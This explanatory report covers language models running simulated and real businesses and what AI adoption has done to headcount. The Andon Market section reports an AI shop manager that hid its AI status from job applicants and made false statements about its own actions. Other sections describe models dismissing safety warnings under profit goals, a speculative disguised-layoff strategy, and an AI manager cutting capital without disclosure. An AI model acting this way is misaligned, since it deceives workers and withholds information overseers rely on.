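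An AI system that controlled both the targets and the hiring budget could combine the two practices by raising the required rate, dismissing workers who missed it and leaving their posts empty. Employers usually owe no severance to workers they dismiss for poor performance, so this could be cheaper than an open layoff. In the earlier example of a 100-person firm with 14 surplus workers, severance alone came to $420,000. Neither Amazon nor Uber is known to have used its software this way, but a system told to maximise profit would have a financial reason to do so. The company could present the dismissals as individual failures.

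## Language models in charge of simulated and real businesses

No employer appears to have given software control of both its performance targets and its hiring budget. The closest tests are simulated companies and a few very small real businesses run by language models. In nearly all of them, the model's goal is profit or cash, as it would be in an AI-run firm. But most of the simulated companies have no employees, and the real businesses have very few.

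### Running an invented company

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts language models in charge of NovaMind, an invented company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers and runs for 500 simulated days. The model sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and customer support, and negotiates with large customers. The model's score is the cash left on the last day, and the run ends early if the cash runs out.

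The model is never told how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and complaints. Advertising and development cost money immediately but bring in income only weeks later, while rivals keep improving their products. At the start of each simulated week, the model loses its working context except for its instructions and a file of its own notes.

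The Princeton researchers tested sixteen models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more than the starting $1 million. The table shows those three, three others and a simple program that uses no language model.

| Model | Cash at the end of its best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
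| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.8 million | – |

The other ten were Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GLM 5.2 and 5.1, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. None of them kept more than about $75,000.

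The program with fixed rules keeps prices constant, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator and keeping the best, whereas each model ran the company without practice, so the comparison makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Their unreliability is harder to excuse, since an owner who handed a real company to a model would get only one run. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt at around day 190 in both of its other runs.

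Cutting costs early did not work well. Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled into spending less, waiting and protecting its cash, yet lost more than 90% of it. Claude Fable 5 was still revising its plans late in the run. However, NovaMind starts with nothing to sell, so a cautious manager has little chance of succeeding there. An established company with too many staff would be a fairer test of whether cutting jobs raises profit.

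The end date also affected the results. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8's best run lost its last customer well before that. Payments after day 500 don't count toward the score, so running the business down can be a sensible way to finish with a lot of cash. An AI system running a real business with a profit target for a fixed date would have a similar reason to lay off people whose work brings in money only after that date, such as engineers building next year's product.

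### Competing companies

In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight models compete for the same customers. Each runs a firm with $500,000 in cash for 500 simulated days and decides on prices, stock, marketing, development and production capacity. The score is the final cash plus the resale value of the stock, minus what the firm was worth at the start.

GPT-6 Astra gained $117,000 on average, GPT-5.6 Sol $98,000 and Qwen 3.8 Max $8,000. A firm following fixed rules lost $47,000, and DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Doubao Seed 1.8 all lost more. Of all 216 firms in this market, 145 lost money.

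Production capacity is the closest thing to a workforce in CEO Arena. Downsizing takes a week and expanding takes three to seven, much as laying people off is quicker than hiring and training them. Of the two most successful models, GPT-6 Astra repeatedly trimmed unused capacity and stock, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent more on marketing and capacity, sold more, and downsized when demand weakened. If capacity were staff, Astra's firm would have stayed lean throughout, while Sol's would have hired a lot of people and later laid some of them off. Their profits were fairly similar.

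Part of GPT-5.6 Sol's growth came at its rivals' expense. When it replaced the rule-following firm, it made $132,000 more than that firm had, but its seven rivals together made $221,000 less. Any jobs created by that kind of growth would be partly offset by jobs lost elsewhere. With GPT-6 Astra in the same position, the rivals together made $350,000 more, perhaps because they also spent less. Yan and colleagues offer these explanations as hypotheses, based on the models' notes and accounts.

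### A payroll without layoffs

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts a language model in charge of a simulated company with employees. The model has $200,000 and one simulated year, in which it chooses contracts and assigns employees to them. Whenever a team completes a task, its members become more productive in that kind of work and get a permanent raise, so payroll grows as the company completes more tasks. However, the model cannot hire or fire anyone.

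The only way to hold the payroll down is to put fewer people on each task. If the raise were $100 a month and ten months remained (invented figures), each extra person on a task would cost the company $1,000 in later pay. But a team that is too small misses the deadline, and the company pays a penalty of 35% of the advertised reward. This is a difficult staffing decision, but it concerns how to assign employees to tasks, not how many to employ.

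On YC-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 with more than $1 million. Seven of the twelve models ended below the starting $200,000. The most common cause of bankruptcy was accepting work from clients whose tasks were far larger than advertised. Weaker models also spread their work over many clients, never earned the lighter workloads that come with a client's trust, and declined as pay kept rising. The owners of a real company in that position would consider cutting staff, but YC-Bench doesn't allow layoffs, so it cannot show whether the failing models would have made them or whether doing so would have saved them.

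Two other simulations give the model even less control over staff. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the model acts as finance chief for 132 months and each month can reconcile the accounts, try to raise money or do nothing. Only 16% of runs across eleven models lasted the full period, and a small model did significantly better than one more than forty times its size. The company's spending changes independently of the model's choices, so the model cannot save a failing firm by cutting costs.

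Another simulation, unrelated to the Princeton one, is also called CEO-Bench. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked five small models (Gemma 4, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen-Plus, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Nemotron Nano) to move capital between a company's business units after reading conflicting advice from four simulated executives. Across 13 scenarios, the models were good at producing plans that obeyed the rules and weakest at judging how drastic a plan should be. They tended towards caution when the signals were mixed. Cutting a unit's funding would often mean cutting jobs there, but the scenarios cover only the budget decisions.

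None of these five simulations lets a model hire people or lay them off. In the Princeton benchmark, the nearest equivalent is cutting the budget for customer support. A model that halves this budget faces none of the costs that come from employing people, such as severance or resignations in protest, and it can restore the money a week later. But the cut still does harm, because unsolved problems make customers value the product less. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can find the right level of spending when savings show up before losses, a difficulty that also makes layoffs easy to misjudge.

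Adding employees to such a simulation would be simple, but the designers would have to decide how much a layoff harms the remaining staff and customer service. Any competent model would learn to cut deeply if they made layoffs nearly harmless and to keep everybody if they made them very harmful, so the result would largely repeat their assumption. The outcome would mean little unless those figures came from real firms' records.

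By December 2026 developers had released newer versions of most of these models, so the rankings may already be out of date. In the Princeton benchmark, GPT-5.5's best complete run ended with $33,000, while the best from its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, ended with $11.3 million.

### How a profit mandate changes a model's judgement

An AI manager planning layoffs would have to weigh warnings from inside the firm, such as a report that a team is already overworked. An experiment by Eric So of the MIT Sloan School of Management tested how a profit goal changes a model's response to warnings, although none of the warnings concerned layoffs.

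*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models as financial assistants at an invented manufacturer with $85 million in revenue. In each trial, the model read one internal document containing an ambiguous warning. In one document, workplace accidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the level regulators require firms to record. Another described a cluster of near-accidents on one shift, and the third described a chemical on the border between two hazard categories. In each document, an in-house expert gave a plausible reason not to worry.

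The instructions differed in a single paragraph, which was absent in a third of the trials. In another third, it told the model to maximise profitability and said that good judgement meant neither raising needless alarms nor missing real risks. In the rest, it also described the consequences of both mistakes. Every combination was repeated 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials. A panel of three language models graded the answers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the eight models tested.

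Under the plain profit mandate, the share of judgements that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points. The share recommending that the board hear about the problem fell by nearly a fifth, from 74.4% to 60.5%. When the paragraph described the costs of both mistakes, the effects were a little smaller. The share dismissing the risk rose by 5.4 points, and the share recommending that the board be told fell to 66.0%.

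More than 99% of the models' written reasoning acknowledged the danger, with or without the mandate. But the share arguing that dealing with the problem would save money, for example because an investigation costs less than a lawsuit, fell from 56% without the mandate to 46% with it. The share using profit to justify dismissing the concern rose from 24% to 36%.

Individual models differed widely from these averages. OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini shifted by more than 15 points under the plain mandate and DeepSeek R1 by 12, while Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. ERNIE 4.5 and Seed 1.6 responded mainly when the paragraph described the costs. All eight are old by late 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to any particular current model. They do suggest that the choice of model can matter as much as the wording of the goal, and an owner might have to test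 the firm's model to find out which kind it is.

In a follow-up with four of the models, So removed the sentence about needless alarms and varied only the goal. The table shows how each goal changed risk-dismissing judgements compared with stating no goal.

| Goal in the instructions | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Maximise efficiency | +9.7 |
| Maximise growth | +9.7 |
| Maximise profit | +8.3 |
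| Use sound business judgement | +7.2 |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 |
| Safety only | +0.6 |

The models became more permissive by similar amounts when given a goal of profit, growth or "sound business judgement". A safety goal produced no detectable shift, so simply having a goal does not explain the change. Adding a safety goal to the profit goal made the shift only slightly smaller, and the experiment was too small to show whether owners could reduce the effect of a profit mandate by adding a line about protecting people.

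If the same thing happens with staffing, an AI manager told to maximise profit would give too little weight to ambiguous reports that a team cannot cope, and would pass fewer of them to the board. This matters most in firms where a person must approve the system's decisions, because that person depends on the system for information. The experiment gives less reason to worry about obvious dangers, since according to So, every model raised the alarm about clear-cut hazards such as an immediate fire risk, whatever its goal.

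Owners might instead monitor an AI manager by reading what it writes to its staff. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, tested this in a simulated trading firm where the model Llama 3.3 played a founder, a manager and two traders. The manager wrote each trader a review and divided a fixed pot of 2.0 units of capital between them. When the founder's instructions attached consequences to poor performance, the average gap between the traders' shares rose from 0.55 to 0.85 units.

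The manager's messages gave little sign of this, and only 0.3% of them contained an explicit threat to take capital away. The tone of the reviews was only a partial guide to cuts. Of the 195 clearly favourable reviews that came with a change in capital, 66 came with a cut, compared with 24 of 29 unfavourable reviews.

The study is small, with a single model and two traders, and its list of threatening phrases missed at least three threats of dismissal. The difference in the gap also becomes borderline when one of the five levels of pressure is left out. Still, anyone supervising an AI manager can easily follow the practical advice, which is to check how it allocates money and shifts as well as what it writes, because it might cut the shifts of a worker with good reviews without telling them.

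### Vending machines and a lunchroom shop

Andon Labs, the San Francisco start-up behind most of the real trials, worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, which put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, sold tungsten cubes at a loss after staff persuaded it to, and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In the second phase, a newer model and better tools for tracking stock, customers and payments largely ended the loss-making weeks, The Next Web reported, although Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and impostors. After a year, Lukas Petersson, the start-up's co-founder, told Fortune (2026), "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) had reported that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular help from the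 team, and that they often put pleasing customers ahead of profit.

Unlike these businesses, Andon Labs' café in Stockholm and its shop in San Francisco have staff to manage. Both started with no staff, and the first staffing decision in each was to hire. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the agent in charge advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without human help.

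### Andon Market

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood at $7,500 a month. It gave Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop, stay within the budget and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card.

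According to the Observer, the founders were more interested in finding out what Luna could not handle than in making retail profits. When the shop opened in April 2026, SFist (2026) reported that they had said they did not expect it to be lucrative. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone, offering some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that being AI-operated was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would confuse candidates and put off good ones. This resembles So's finding, in that a concern about other people gave way to a business goal. Luna also rejected computer science students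 who had applied out of curiosity, on the sensible ground that they had no retail experience.

Most of its mistakes were ones a human shopkeeper would not make. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to work on the shopfront. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff toilet and put 999 of them on sale. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee asking somebody to come in. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also reports that the AI monitored staff and made false statements about its own actions.

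Such errors lost the shop sales. Two members of a digital psychiatry department in Boston tried to buy something in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept any form of payment because nobody had authorised it. The pair then spent about two weeks emailing Luna to buy two mugs, which arrived broken. An employee with a till and permission to use it would have made the sale in a minute. The workers could have brought in more money if the manager had let them, and any calculation of who is worth employing needs to include that possibility.

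The shop had made no profit by August. Its account had fallen from $100,000 to about $61,200 in five months, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Petersson blamed Luna's leniency and poor business sense, but rent may explain most of the loss. Five months at $7,500 comes to $37,500, nearly the whole fall.

It is unclear whether wages for the staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs, also come from the account. At an assumed $25 an hour, two full-time workers would cost about $43,000 over the same five months. The shop would have needed substantial sales income to cover that, so the lab may well be paying the wages separately. If it is, cutting staff would not improve the balance that Luna is supposed to protect, and the shop does not test whether a profit mandate leads to layoffs.

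### A dismissal over lateness

Six days before it hired anyone, Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of the model's working memory, the limited amount of text it can consider at once. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, once by 68 minutes when nobody else was there to open the shop. Luna formally recorded only six of the 17, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises technology news. TechFeed also mentions other problems, such as buying snacks on the company card.

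For months, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training but left the worker's contract unchanged. It had also told staff not to worry too much about being late. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, someone at Andon Labs eventually asked it to do "a deep memory search" for its own rules and to consider whether the employee was really the right fit.

Even then, Luna first proposed a formal warning. It recommended dismissal only after the lab's staff replied that they had already spoken formally to the employee several times in person, without effect. This exchange comes from 凤凰网's *全球首例：人类员工因23个班次迟到17次被“AI老板”开除* (2026), a Chinese summary of TIME magazine's report. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Luna had advised having a person dismiss the employee in a conversation.

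The lab's question was leading, since a manager who asks whether somebody is "the right fit" usually has doubts already. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, presents the case as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss. The case is at least as good an example of a company using an AI system to reach a decision its own staff were already leaning towards.

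Andon Labs disclosed the dismissal in August 2026 and acknowledged that Luna had needed a reminder. Petersson argued that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner, and that the experiment did not show AI managers to be more ruthless than people. That is hard to dispute in this case, since few shop managers would tolerate 17 late arrivals. But Luna was lenient mainly because it had lost its own rules, and an agent with a better memory would have sent the formal warning after the third late arrival.

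The lab also replayed the situation with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same conclusion as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the lab's prompts, they show how models answer when asked, but give little evidence of whether the models would have acted unprompted. Reports disagree on which model Luna was using. The Next Web and, in April, SFist named Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star named the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, so the lab may have changed the model between reports.

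Petersson expects the leniency to disappear. He warned that developers increasingly train models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. His company sells its expertise in this kind of risk, but his forecast fits the other evidence reasonably well. The agents in its 2025 report gave away money to please customers, and Luna repeatedly let an employee off. Both are habits of models trained to be agreeable in conversation. In So's experiment, the models judged a document and never dealt with the people affected, and several became harsher when given the goal of profit. An AI manager that sets headcount from a spreadsheet would be working in conditions closer to those in So's experiment than to Luna's.

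Ynetnews quotes employees who found reporting to an AI manager "nauseating" and "disgusting", but one who had worked part-time at the shop since it opened told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that the manager was close to a non-entity. He had found the dismissed colleague unreliable and was more worried by Luna's failure to make money. Only three people were hired before the dismissal, so these remarks cannot show how a larger workforce would react.

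Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the project has "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon Labs, and admits that reporting on the dismissal helps the company. The publicity is a reason for caution, since the lab chose which events to announce and supplied most of the details. Even so, much of what it published is unflattering, including the lost handbook and the lack of profit.

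### The shop since August

The shop's business does not seem to have improved. An SFGate reporter who visited in September found no customers and nothing useful to buy, and described a shop losing money fast (summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026). Around the same time, Andon Labs announced that it was opening up its platform. Other businesses that use it to manage staff may not offer the guaranteed pay and human review that the lab provides.

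If the shop's balance keeps falling at the rate it did until August, it will last about eight more months, to the spring of 2027, but the lease runs until 2029. The rent is due whether or not the shop opens, so a manager interested only in profit would keep it open only if sales brought in more than the stock and wages cost. With so few customers, they probably do not, so the manager would close the shop, sublet it if the lease allows, and lay off everybody.

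Luna could save a little by shortening the opening hours, but the shop needs at least one person there whenever it is open. Andon Labs would presumably refuse to close the shop, since it runs it to learn from it. The only job loss there that press reports describe is the dismissal over lateness.

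## What companies adopting AI have done with headcount

Andon Market has too few workers for its manager's choices to be much evidence about layoffs. Human executives at large companies have made many more staffing decisions since AI tools arrived. They answer to shareholders, often earn bonuses that depend on profit, and for about four years have been able to buy software that does part of their employees' work. An AI manager told to maximise profit would face nearly the same choice. If deep cuts were clearly profitable with today's tools, some of these executives would probably have found out by now, and their rivals would have copied them. The record is still an imperfect guide, because executives who dislike firing people may have passed up profitable cuts, and those who follow fashion may have made unprofitable ones.

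A language model in charge of staffing might also imitate these executives. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 play the finance chief of a named company and answer survey questions that the real person had answered about their optimism about the economy. Across 6,075 responses from 2002 to 2025, the model's answers matched the real ones reasonably well. But when it had none of the person's earlier answers to work from, its answers varied only about a quarter as much as the real executives' did. Nobody has repeated the test with headcount. If the pattern carried over, AI managers would start from what a typical executive thinks and disagree with one another much less than executives do.

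### What executives report

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 US financial executives near the end of 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. The executives reported that AI had almost no effect on their companies' headcount in 2025. For 2026, executives at companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7% on average, while those at smaller companies expected it to increase headcount by about 0.1%.

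Weighted to represent the whole economy, the answers imply about 502,000 fewer US jobs in 2026, or less than 0.4% of the total. The margin of error puts the figure between 262,000 and 741,000. Finance and high-skill services account for about three-quarters of the loss.

Half of the executives wrote that AI would replace no roles in their company, and 44% described some replacement. Companies that listed more kinds of jobs as replaceable expected larger cuts. Executives described AI as replacing office and administrative work about twice as often as helping with it.

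Two other findings help to explain why the expected cuts are so small. Baslandze and colleagues found larger productivity gains at companies that had bought AI to improve their products or reach more customers, but no reliable link between gains and a wish to cut labour costs. Companies were also spending little on AI. The median large company expected to spend $258 per employee in 2026, and the median small one $357, which is around half of one per cent of the cost of a worker on $60,000 a year. A company spending so little has probably given its staff an AI assistant rather than handed whole jobs to software.

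A larger survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia had similar results. More than 90% of firms reported no measurable effect of AI on employment, according to People Matters' *90% of firms see no measurable AI impact on productivity or jobs*. About 70% of the firms were using AI, but ITPro reported that a quarter of the top executives never used it themselves and two-thirds used it for at most an hour and a half a week. Some of them may therefore have an outdated idea of what it can do.

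Purchase records avoid this problem. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked AI spending through Ramp, a corporate card company, to workforce records for 21,559 US firms. The firms that spent most on AI increased their headcount by about 10% in the two years after they adopted it, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no significant change.

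Even the heavy spenders spent little on AI compared with wages. They averaged $33.67 per employee per month over their first three months, against $2.78 for the light spenders, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. That comes to about $404 a year, only slightly more than the median small company in the executive survey planned to spend. The study is therefore evidence about firms that buy their staff good tools, but only weak evidence about firms that pay for AI to do a large share of the work.

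Growth may also have led to the AI spending, since a start-up that has just raised money will buy software and hire people in the same months. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Fortune (2026) that many of the firms were already growing fast before they adopted AI and grew even faster afterward. This makes it less likely that AI caused large cuts at these firms, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the hiring.

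Murray's *How artificial intelligence impacts the US labor market* summarises older research, covering 2014 to 2023, in which companies that adopted AI also increased their revenue, profits and employment. Jobs more exposed to AI did not shrink relative to others, because other effects, such as the growth of the firms using AI, offset the loss of tasks to it. Most of that period came before businesses had capable language models.

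### Fewer young recruits

Payroll records show a change that is largely absent from the executives' answers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from the payroll processor ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or do.

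They found no general loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed group of occupations rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If young workers' employment in the exposed occupations had also grown by 10%, every 100 jobs would have become 110 instead of 89, so the shortfall is 19%. The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

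Young workers' employment fell in the most exposed jobs because companies hired fewer of them, as Raymond and Dillon found for programmers. Since 2022, young workers in these jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, and departures fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. The fall in employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while young workers' employment held up where people mostly use it to help with tasks.

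Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's economists pointed to interest rates, while others pointed to overhiring in the technology industry or to remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows the difference in job growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed.

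| Comparison allows for | Gap in job growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Working from home | −15 |
| Share of college graduates | −9 |
| All three | −8 |

Accounting for interest rates makes no difference to the gap, but accounting for education halves it, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Recent graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or because AI is good at the kind of work they do. Employment trends in the exposed occupations also differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than at ADP's firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as descriptive, not causal, so 19% is closer to an upper limit on AI's effect on young workers' jobs than to a best estimate.

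### Why the findings are compatible

The number of employees aged 22 to 25 depends entirely on recent hiring, because everyone ages out of the group within four years. A company of 1,000 that recruits ten 22-year-olds a year, all of whom stay, always has 40 employees in the group. If it halves its recruitment to five a year, the number falls to 30 after two years and 20 after four. By then, a payroll study would show young employment down by half, but the finance chief could truthfully report no layoffs, and total headcount would be only 2% lower.

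The two estimates are also roughly the same size. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the employees in the ADP data, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start, so this group held under 6% of all jobs. If AI caused the whole shortfall, and companies hired nobody older instead, it reduced these firms' jobs by at most about 1.2% over three and a half years, or about 0.3% a year. The executives expected a loss of a little under 0.4% in 2026.

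Differences between firms explain much of the remaining disagreement. The ADP data over-represent large companies, which are the ones whose executives expect AI to reduce headcount, while many firms in the Ramp study were growing quickly. If an insurer with a stable number of policies and a software start-up that is turning customers away buy the same tool, the insurer may stop hiring clerks to increase profit, while the start-up may recruit for the same reason.

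Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, and the bank forecasts that AI could displace about one worker in eleven (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared, so the small cuts to date may understate what companies will eventually do.

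Human executives have two reasons to delay layoffs until a slump. While sales are growing, a company can put spare staff to use, which is a sound reason for any profit-maximising manager to wait, human or AI. Layoffs are also easier to justify when other companies are making them, but that would matter little to an AI manager with no reputation to protect. An AI manager might therefore cut jobs earlier than people do, without cutting more in total.

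### Cuts that companies attribute to AI

A few companies have made or planned large job cuts that they link to AI. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, laid off about 40% of its roughly 10,000 employees and gave AI as the reason, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. Salesforce, which sells business software, cut 4,000 workers in September 2025 and said its own AI agents had replaced some support engineers, according to the newsletter Briefs. HP expects to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs as part of a plan to raise productivity with AI, CBS News reported.

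Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*), or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, according to the BLS, so the total equals about four days of ordinary layoffs and dismissals.

The count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. It leaves out hiring freezes and attrition, which the payroll evidence suggests are the more common response. Goldman's own model, which is meant to include these, estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June 2026.

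The count also depends on what companies choose to announce. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks the reasons employers give for job cuts, recorded 54,836 cuts citing AI in all of 2025 and 101,743 in the first half of 2026, according to Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026). In May there were 38,579, about 40% of all the cuts it recorded that month. By October the monthly figure had dropped 97%, to 1,265, though AI had not become less able to do people's work. A few big announcements can dominate a month, and executives may have found that AI was no longer a helpful reason to give.

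Critics accuse companies of "AI washing", or attributing layoffs to AI to look forward-thinking. Kharazian told Fortune that the big technology companies "definitely overhired during the pandemic" and that some now blame AI for the correction. Goldman's analysts found from company accounts that companies announcing layoffs in 2025 had faster growth in investment, debt and interest costs than similar companies in the same industry, and slower profit growth (Clifford, 2025, *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising*). These companies had reason to cut costs with or without AI. 560 The Answer's *From Cisco to Block, more companies are pointing to AI* adds that companies' explanations are often vague and that they seldom give AI as the only reason.

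The charge probably holds for much of the total, but not all of it. Salesforce's account of its support staff is plausible, because Goldman sees AI reducing employment in customer service, and the executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues often mentioned it as work that AI replaces. Block is harder to judge. Dorsey's cut was far larger than the 0.7% that large companies expected on average, and a company can announce that AI will do the work long before anyone can check whether it does.

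Companies can also cut jobs to pay for AI, even when AI doesn't take over the work. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, argues that the money for these roles is going to AI whether or not it replaces the people in them. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes companies that laid off staff to free up capital before investing in AI. Under the labour-demand rule, a firm that can borrow at a reasonable rate has no reason to do this. But if the owners gave an AI manager a single fixed budget for staff and computing, it might lay off profitable workers because spending the money on computing looked more profitable.

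### How share prices responded

Many executives hold shares, and owners might well judge an AI manager by the share price. If layoff announcements reliably raised that price, the AI would have a reason to make them even when the cuts didn't help the business. The best way to test this is an event study, which measures how a company's shares move around an announcement, usually after subtracting the market's movement, and averages the result over many companies so that unrelated news cancels out.

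Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues studied hundreds of announcements of AI investments and AI-related layoffs by US public companies over five years. The average share-price return on the layoff announcements was close to zero, and more than half had returns that were negative or close to zero. Block was an exception, and its shares jumped.

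Goldman's analysts found that investors responded slightly worse to the layoffs of 2025. Investors used to welcome job cuts made as part of a strategic restructuring. Shares fell by 2% on average when companies attributed recent cuts to benign causes such as automation, and fell further when companies cited restructuring. Clifford reports that the analysts think investors did not believe the stated reasons and took the layoffs as a sign of trouble.

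A more dramatic figure comes from a CNBC count of 23 large companies that had tied layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, 13 of them were trading below their price on the day of the announcement, by around 25% on average, according to Briefs. This is much weaker evidence, because the average leaves out the ten companies whose shares had not fallen, and the periods run to many months, during which a great deal else happened. Nike's shares fell by about 35% after it cut nearly 800 distribution jobs, but a cut that small would not explain such a large fall at a company of Nike's size.

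An AI manager could learn very little from its own company's layoff announcements. Suppose the share price typically moves by 5% on the day of an announcement for unrelated reasons, such as quarterly results published at the same time. The AI would need about 50 announcements to detect an average effect of 2%, and no company makes that many, so it would have to rely on what happened at other firms. If it used the average result across those firms, it would expect no gain from announcing layoffs. If it relied on news coverage, it might give too much weight to Block.

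The averages measure only how investors reacted to the news. A profitable layoff can produce a return of zero if investors had already expected it, and a fall of 2% may reflect what the layoff revealed about the company's prospects more than the harm it did. This gives a system with a share-price target a further incentive to reduce headcount through attrition, which needs no announcement and gives investors less reason to suspect trouble. The system could choose attrition even when open layoffs would cost less.

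### Management jobs

The best firm-level evidence that technology lets companies run with fewer managers comes from research on robots. *The Robot Revolution* (Jay Dixon, Bryan Hong and Lynn Wu, 2021) found that Canadian firms that invested in robots went on to employ more people in total but fewer managers. The remaining supervisors were each responsible for more workers.

Dixon, Hong and Wu argue that firms with robots need fewer managers to check the work because robots make production more consistent and easier to measure. Firms that bought robots also made more use of pay tied to individual performance, which fits this explanation. They seem to have bought the robots more to improve quality than to save on labour. The results are associations, since firms that choose to buy robots differ from those that don't, and findings about production-line robots may not apply to language models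 in offices. But monitoring software also makes work easier to measure, and at the Asian call centre it could do the call-review work of about 12 managers.

Few executives expect AI to replace managers. Those surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues described AI as helping with management work about seven times as often as they described it as replacing that work. But they were senior managers themselves and may have overestimated how hard jobs like theirs are to replace.

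Companies have also reduced their share of managers for reasons that have little to do with AI. In September 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told its divisions to raise the ratio of other staff to managers by at least 15% within about six months, saying the aim was to reduce bureaucracy. A division with 1,000 workers and 100 managers could do this by cutting to about 87 managers or by hiring 150 more workers. If human executives can do without this many managers before adopting new technology, a stricter human might also have cut some of the management jobs that an AI manager would cut.

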